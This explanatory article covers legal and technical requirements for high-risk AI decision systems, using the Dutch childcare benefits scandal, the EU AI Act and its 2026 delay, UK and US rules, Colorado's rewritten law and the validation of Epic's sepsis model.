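# Safety, bias, privacy and human review requirements for high-risk AI systems in use

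## How AI systems enter decisions about people, and what the law asks of them

Employers, banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to, treat, cover, investigate or pay. Most of these systems turn what an organisation knows about a person into a score or category. An official then acts on it, or a fixed rule determines what happens. Because a mistake can make someone lose a job or a home, law and professional practice require organisations to make sure that the system works safely where they use it, does not discriminate, and keeps within the limits on personal data, and that a person can check and overturn its results. A system involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal failed to meet all four requirements.

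### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so families must repay any overpayment. From 2011, political pressure pushed the tax administration's benefits office towards fighting fraud, and in 2013 the office began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in detail in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of applicants for childcare benefit").

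One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Not holding it raised the risk score, although the office's director told investigators that this could not produce a high score by itself. A foreigner's entitlement to the benefit depends on lawful residence in the country, but the model had no indicator for that, only the less precise one for citizenship. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful because it was unnecessary, and discriminatory because the distinction had no objective justification. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer predicted anything.

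A case worker looked at the applications that the model selected but could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax administration confirmed in writing that the case worker "does not know why the system selects a case". The office also could not show that the model was sound. It had kept no documentation of training runs before March 2016, and the finance minister later conceded that the citizenship indicator had lacked proper, objective support. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities never assessed the risks to people's rights before using the model.

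A high score could delay a family's payment and bring a demand for documents. The consequences were far worse if an official then labelled the parent a fraudster. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros, and labelled parents who owed more than €3,000 were by default not allowed to repay in instalments. Amnesty International estimates that tens of thousands of parents and carers were falsely accused. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The finance minister accepted the findings of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined him €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality, including the citizenship indicator.

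The model was only part of the scandal, and a small part according to Amnesty International. The rules on recovering money would have ruined families however the office had chosen its cases. Officials also used nationality without any model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Still, the model's selections were very uneven. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for everyone else in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. Descent is a wider category than citizenship, and the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so the citizenship indicator probably does not explain the whole gap.

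### From data to score to decision

The Dutch model worked in much the same way as most such systems. It used indicators such as the number of children or the distance between home and nursery, drawn from the parent's form and data the state already held. The office trained the model on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a number of points, and the system used it every month to score all new applications from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score. The scores primarily rank applications, and only testing can show whether a score of 0.8 also means an 80% chance of an error.

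A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the point at which the output changes from "no" to "yes". The accounts that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens collected differ a little on how the threshold worked. The benefits office said that in principle staff checked every application above 0.8, and then the highest scores below it. An employee said that the applications with the 100 highest scores went to case workers. With a fixed score, the same application is treated the same way every month. If the office checks a fixed number of applications instead, a family's chance of being checked also depends on who else applied and how many staff the office has.

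At the decision stage, applications that the model did not select were approved automatically and then paid. Only the selected ones went to a person. Other deployments involve people at a different point or not at all. A recruitment tool may reject everyone below the threshold before a recruiter opens any CVs, and a hospital system may only raise an alert that a doctor is free to ignore.

Any yes-or-no output can turn out in four ways. If the system flags an application that really is faulty, that is a true positive; if it flags a correct one, a false positive. A faulty application that slips through is a false negative, and a correct one that passes is a true negative. Three rates built on these counts recur throughout the subject:

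- The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it fails to flag.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the trait.

Some invented numbers show how differently these behave. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them faulty, and tries two thresholds.

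| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 200 |
| Correct, flagged (false positives) | 950 | 190 |
| Faulty, passed (false negatives) | 100 | 300 |
| Correct, passed (true negatives) | 8,550 | 9,310 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 51% |

At the lower threshold, the system wrongly flags only one in ten of the 950 families who filed a correct application, yet these families make up seven in ten of those it flags. This is because correct applications outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, since the system gets 89.5% of cases right at this threshold, while an office that flagged nobody would get 95% right.

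Raising the threshold spares 760 families a needless check and lets 200 more faulty applications through. Statistics cannot determine whether that is a good trade, because it depends on what a check does to a family and what a wrong payment costs the state. In the Netherlands, a check could mean months without money. The positive predictive value also depends on the share of applications that are faulty. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applications were faulty and the error rates stayed at 10% and 20%, it would rise from 30% to 67% with no change to the system, so a figure measured in one town or year may not hold in the next.

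Even a table like this one understates the problems in the Dutch case, for two reasons. First, the model predicted *incorrect* applications, but officials treated many incorrect applications as *fraudulent*. A parent who forgot a signature would count as a true positive in the statistics despite being innocent of fraud. Second, an organisation that investigates only the people it flags never finds out how many faulty cases it missed. It cannot calculate its false negative rate unless it also checks a sample of the people it did not flag, and if it retrains the model on its own investigations, the model learns mostly about the kind of people the organisation already suspected.

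### Who is involved, and which rules meet

Three parties appear in nearly every rule on the subject. The provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name; American laws usually use the term "developer". The deployer, such as an employer, bank, hospital or public agency, uses the system in its own work. The affected person is the applicant, patient or claimant about whom the system produces an output. This person usually has no contract with the provider and may not know that the provider exists. The Dutch tax administration programmed its own model, so it was both provider and deployer. More often a deployer buys the system, so one organisation knows how it works and another knows the people it is used on.

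Four bodies of rules apply to these parties, each built for a different worry:

- Product safety law makes whoever puts a product on the market show that it is safe enough for its purpose, and keep watching it afterwards.
- Data protection law limits which personal data an organisation may use and for what, and gives people rights over that use, including rights against some automated decisions.
- Anti-discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex (disparate treatment), and forbids neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification (disparate impact).
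- Professional duty holds doctors, lawyers, social workers and others to the standard of care of their profession, whether or not a machine advised them.

Safety, bias, privacy and human review requirements overlap. The Dutch fine for discrimination came from a privacy regulator, which reasoned that discriminatory data processing cannot be "fair", as data protection law requires. The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the method of product safety law, placing duties mainly on providers before a system reaches the market. But it also covers harms that product law rarely dealt with, such as an unfair rejection for a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly in a hiring decision or a benefit application. The Commission considers the older laws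 insufficient to deal with this problem.

The Act's main duties cover high-risk systems, those whose use can seriously harm health, safety or rights, but these duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for a list of uses that includes employment, education and credit. According to the law firm Cooley, companies and member states objected to the pace, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. According to its recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and other guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the date would have raised compliance costs by more than the legislators thought justified. The deadline is now 2 December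 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying obligations, from risk management to technical documentation, remain unchanged. Even so, a job applicant in early 2027 will have only the older laws to rely on. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A benefits agency that puts a high-risk scoring system into service before December 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

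The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act and regulates automated decisions mainly through data protection law, which it has recently loosened. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* replaced the old Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

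In the United States, Colorado and California have written their own rules, while federal agencies follow instructions from the White House budget office. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the office gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The two state dates below apply unless Congress overrides the laws or a court blocks them.

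| Regime | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Use of personal data, including some automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Banned uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025; additions from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk, listed uses | Employment, education, credit and others | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
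| EU AI Act: high-risk, regulated products | AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| EU AI Act: older high-risk systems for public authorities | Systems already in use, design unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | 5 February 2026 |
| US federal agencies: memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies' own "high-impact" AI | Minimum safeguards due by 3 April 2026 |
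| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated systems in consequential decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Businesses' use of such technology in significant decisions | 1 January 2027 |

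## What makes a use of AI "high-risk"

The heaviest duties in these laws apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider or deployer first has to determine whether its system qualifies. Under EU law, that depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. In Colorado, it depends on whether an output affects a decision about someone, and for US federal agencies, on whether an output is a principal basis for the agency's actions. The three tests give different results for some very common tools, including the kind of fraud filter that the Dutch benefits office used.

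### The EU test

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes into the high-risk category. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer usually qualifies this way, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

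In July 2026 the European Union narrowed this route in the same regulation that postponed the deadlines. A component is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on someone would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. Industrial machinery no longer falls under the Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

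Most high-risk systems that help make decisions about people are classified through the other route, Article 6(2) and Annex III. The annex lists eight areas and particular uses within each.

| Area in Annex III | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
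| 3. Education | Admission, marking, judging the right level of education, detecting cheating |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment, including targeted job advertisements; managing workers |
| 5. Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage |
| 6. Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim or of offending, polygraphs, reliability of evidence, profiling in investigations |
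| 7. Migration and borders | Polygraphs, risk assessment, examining visa and asylum applications, identification |
| 8. Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can extend it only by a formal legal act. It includes health insurance pricing but not car insurance pricing, and it omits the software that private landlords use to screen tenants.

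A system with a listed use can still escape the category under Article 6(3) if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

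In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. Sorting university applications by the level of study applied for is a procedural task, but ranking them or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not. A tool may clarify the wording of a finished decision but may not propose a materially different one. Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but recommending how to decide the case is not. Because these four conditions are the only ones, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by proving in some other way that its system is harmless.

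Even a system that meets a condition for exemption stays high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict whether they will repay a loan is. The Commission gives the example of software that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its earlier ones. This software could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. Since most of the listed uses involve evaluating people, the exemption mainly helps software that handles documents.

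Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk rules. They must write down their assessment before the system reaches the market and register the system in a public EU database, although the July amendments reduced the information required. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

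### Purpose, people and agents in the draft guidelines

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

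The EU test depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition works well for a CV-ranking product but badly for a general chatbot, whose provider may specify no particular use. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would become part of the intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

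In its draft, the Commission decides whether a provider intended a high-risk use partly by whether that use is foreseeable. This is probably the most contestable passage in the draft, because the Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside that purpose. If the final version keeps this reading, providers of general assistants will have to either clearly exclude the Annex III uses in all their materials or meet the full high-risk requirements.

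A deployer can also make an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. An organisation that does this takes over the provider's duties, as does one that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. The Commission gives the example of a background-check tool that labels job applicants low, medium or high risk. The tool counts as high-risk because, although a case worker formally reviews the files, employers may drop applicants labeled "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

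The Commission applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which carry out a chain of linked actions on their own. When an agent's components together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system and exempts none of them. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by dividing its product into small enough pieces. Suppose one component extracts applicants' work histories, another compares them with the job description, and a third drafts interview invitations. The provider could not exempt the first and third by calling them procedural. A component can stay outside the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not shape the examination of an individual case.

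### How Colorado replaced its 2024 law

Colorado started with an approach close to the EU's. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Employers' duties would have included risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The public radio station KUNC reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) that Polis signed the bill with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. In 2025, prominent Democrats, including the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, persuaded the legislature to delay the law until 30 June 2026.

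On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to block the law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports its main argument, that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. xAI argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change its training data and its standing instructions to the model to suit the state's opinions. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the company also invoked due process, equal protection and the rule against state laws that unduly burden trade between states.

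The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the law itself compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. The reasoning behind such an argument is that a company that must avoid unequal results may end up treating people differently by group to make the results equal.

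The court never ruled on any of this. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the law, and a magistrate judge agreed in late April. The order also protected companies from penalties for violations up to two weeks after any ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 9 May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, after two years and three sessions of attempts to amend the original law, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the bill on 14 May, replacing the 2024 law before it had applied to anyone.

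The new law also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It requires developers to give deployers documentation about the system. Deployers must tell people that they are using the system, explain adverse outcomes and, within limits, offer human review.

According to HR Dive (2026), xAI had 28 days after Colorado adopted a replacement law to file an amended complaint in its lawsuit or seek an injunction. That period ended on 11 June if counted from the governor's signature, but whether xAI filed anything is not publicly known. The lawsuit's central argument mostly no longer applies, because the new law does not require developers to alter their models. A new challenge would probably have to target the disclosure duties instead. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies to both developers and deployers.

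### "Materially influence" and "high-impact"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The attorney general may adopt rules with presumptions and examples, which could change which uses are covered.

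The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but long exclusions greatly narrow its coverage in some of these areas. Most health-care providers and health insurers are exempt from the main duties, except as employers, because a federal health privacy law already regulates them. The law treats other insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. It also excludes advertising, fraud prevention, and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

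In federal agencies, the equivalent category is "high-impact" AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines it in memorandum M-25-21 as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or access to important services. The definition applies with or without human oversight. The memorandum lists fifteen categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis, including medical diagnosis, pre-employment screening and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

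If a use is high-impact, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators, or stop using it. An agency that finds its own system is not high-impact avoids a good deal of this work. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Limited pilot projects and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that waivers existed under the Biden administration too, but agencies must now disclose them publicly. The Federation of American Scientists sees a growing risk of fragmented governance and uneven protection across the federal government. PolicyRisk, a policy tracker, listed the memorandum as in force in May 2026, and no replacement has surfaced since.

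The three thresholds differ in how much the AI must influence a decision. Suppose a loan officer weighs five factors equally, and one is an AI credit score. In the EU, the scoring system is high-risk because its provider supplies it to judge creditworthiness, however little weight the officer gives the score. Colorado's law applies if the score changes the outcome. In a federal loan programme, the agency could argue that one factor in five is not "a principal basis" for the decision, although the word "a" allows for more than one principal basis.

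### Four hard cases

The EU and Colorado rules do not apply yet, so the answers below are interpretations of the texts. In the federal column, the deployer is a federal agency, such as a veterans' hospital.

| Tool | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | Federal memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises CVs | Probably exempt if it only restates facts; high-risk if it evaluates | Excluded | Not high-impact if staff also read the CVs |
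| Ranks CVs | High-risk | Covered if the ranking affects who advances | High-impact if the ranking largely decides who advances |
| General chatbot, used by a nurse for triage | High-risk in emergency care unless the provider clearly excludes such use | Hospital largely exempt | High-impact if the nurse relies on the answer |
| Filter for benefit fraud | Probably high-risk | Excluded | High-impact if it decides whose payment is held up |

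An AI tool that summarises CVs can leave out something that would have won the applicant an interview. The European Commission treats tools as exempt from high-risk status if they convert file formats, sort degrees into standard categories or display an unaltered employment history. A summary that comments on how well the applicant fits the job evaluates a person, which counts as profiling and rules out the exemption. Colorado's law excludes summarising tools unless they also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A tool that drops career breaks from every summary without saying so might therefore fall outside that law, even though the omission affects who is hired. Under the federal test, the classification depends on whether hiring staff still open the CVs, because if they stop, the summaries become the principal basis for their choice.

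**The CV ranker** is clearly high-risk in the EU, because the Commission gives an almost identical tool as an example. Recruiters in that example may override the ranking, but the system stays high-risk because the ranking remains a primary input. Colorado's definition expressly mentions ranking, but the deployer still has to find that the ranking affected the outcome. The tool may fall outside the definition if a recruiter reads all 40 applications in full and consults the ranking only afterwards, though it is hardly credible that a recruiter would do this with 4,000.

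Annex III covers triage in emergency health care, so using a chatbot to sort routine appointments would fall outside that entry. In an emergency department, whether the chatbot is high-risk depends largely on how its provider presents it. If the provider advertises it as an assistant for every task, it would be high-risk under the Commission's draft. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes medical triage, a hospital that adopts the chatbot for triage anyway takes on the provider's duties. The hospital may have to meet them without the technical documentation, because a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses need not hand it over. The outcome is less clear when a single nurse uses the chatbot for triage on her own initiative. That looks like misuse rather than a new intended purpose, and the provider and the hospital may both be unaware of it.

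Colorado does not treat a general chatbot as high-risk if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The nurse's intention might defeat this exclusion, but the health-care exemption would normally cover the hospital anyway. The federal test is the easiest to apply here because patient risk assessment is on OMB's list and the test depends on the actual or expected use, regardless of the provider's intent.

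The Dutch model was a fraud filter. In the EU, such a filter probably belongs to the entry on eligibility for public benefits, and it profiles applicants, so no exemption is available. If the filter determines who gets paid automatically and who waits, a provider has only a weak argument that choosing files for inspection is not yet evaluating eligibility. Annex III does, however, exclude a bank's filter for financial fraud from the entry on creditworthiness. Colorado excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, while OMB lists the detection of benefit fraud among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The same filter can therefore be presumed high-impact in a federal agency but fall outside the Colorado law in a business.

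### Duties on the system or on the decision

The case for regulating systems in advance is that a design fault recurs wherever deployers use the product, and often only the provider can find and repair it. Applicants who lose out usually cannot tell that anything went wrong, and testing before release does not depend on them noticing the harm and complaining. The Dutch office used citizenship as a risk indicator for years before the data protection authority examined the model.

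However, much of the danger arises after the provider has finished its work. The deployer sets the threshold, decides how much time staff have for each case and determines what happens to the people the system flags. Even a flawless model would not have made the Dutch recovery rules less harsh. The problem is worse with general chatbots, because their providers cannot test for every use. The AI Act partly addresses this by giving deployers duties as well, and some of them must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. But a provider must still document and test a high-risk product even if its customers never harm anyone with it. Legislators in both Brussels and Denver delayed their original timetables as the deadlines approached.

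Attaching duties to the decision avoids much of that burden. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both of Colorado's laws, argues for the new one by pointing to people who are denied a job or housing. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the new law "narrower and more operational" because it no longer treats every business tool with some connection to AI as high-risk. The duties depend on how a tool is actually used, so they can apply when an employer hires with a tool that its maker never meant for hiring, but not when the same tool is used to plan office lunches.

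The weakness is that someone has to recognise the system's influence on a decision. A recruiter who reads the top 20 of 500 ranked CVs may believe that she made every choice herself, and her employer has a reason to agree. Explanations of individual decisions also reveal little about discrimination, which often shows only when someone compares many people's results. The new Colorado law doesn't require that comparison. If it had covered the Dutch model, a parent could have learned that the model used citizenship data, but not that it selected people of foreign descent far more often than others.

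## Safety: showing that a system works where it is used, and keeps working

The provider of a high-risk system has to show that it is safe, meaning that the risk of harm is acceptable in the setting where people use it. Safety is different from accuracy on a test set, which measures how often the system is right on cases collected beforehand. It is also different from robustness, which means holding up under unusual or faulty input, and security, which means resisting people who try to manipulate the system. A hospital alarm for a dangerous infection could do well on all three and still be unsafe because it goes off so often that nurses stop responding. A mediocre alarm might be safe enough on a ward where nurses also check every patient by hand.

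### What the provider must do before release

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, taking into account what it learns after release. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Suppose triage software tends to underrate heart attacks in patients without chest pain. The provider would first try to retrain the model on more such patients. If that failed, it could stop the software from giving a low priority to anyone with certain other symptoms. It could not leave the design alone and only put a warning in the manual.

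The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no threshold, and the provider usually makes the judgment. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would not have covered the harsh Dutch rules on recovering childcare benefit.

The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and choose whichever metric looks best. For example, it could report a fraud filter's high overall accuracy even though most of the filter's flags are wrong.

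Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Robustness may require a backup or fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. The cybersecurity requirements cover attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

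Technical standards were supposed to make "appropriate" more concrete. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A provider preparing now must therefore decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can later trace what happened. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Borrowers may default two years after a credit model assesses them, so a lender that wants to check the model's predictions has to keep some records for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

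### Why a good test result may not carry over

Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a condition (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (90% specificity). Two clinics each use it on 1,000 people.

| | Clinic A: 20% have the condition | Clinic B: 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Ill, missed | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, passed | 720 | 882 |
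| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. A flag is a strong hint of the condition at clinic A, but five in six flags are false at clinic B, so a doctor there could reasonably learn to ignore them.

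A clinic that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before buying a system. Other differences are harder to anticipate because they change the sensitivity and specificity themselves. A hospital's patients may have several illnesses at once, which makes each illness harder to recognise. Its laboratory may return results later, or its nurses may record fewer measurements. A model may also have learned patterns that depend on staff habits where it was trained, such as doctors ordering a certain test when they are already worried.

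### The Epic sepsis model

All of these problems appeared in a model for predicting sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. On the main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), the model reached 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. At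 the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group that stood to gain most from an alert.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

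According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the low one, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic made a better argument by citing another study, of 11,500 patients, that associated the system with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. A weak alarm can still help if it makes staff look at a patient again, although the association does not show that the alarm caused the lower mortality.

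In later work at Michigan, the model's accuracy was about 53% when researchers included only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, HealthITAnalytics reports. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis, so its predictions may have partly repeated what clinicians already thought.

Those results are for the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, while the old version calculated scores in the background. The new version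 did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
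| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Alerts were least reliable at Michigan, because the model was much worse there at recognising patients without sepsis. Prevalence alone would have made them least reliable at MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarest. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there.

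Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and Michigan and Oregon, both referral centres for complex cases, see more hospital-acquired infections. It also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour with no blood count available, and the researchers excluded them. The published figures therefore somewhat overstate how well the model works for patients.

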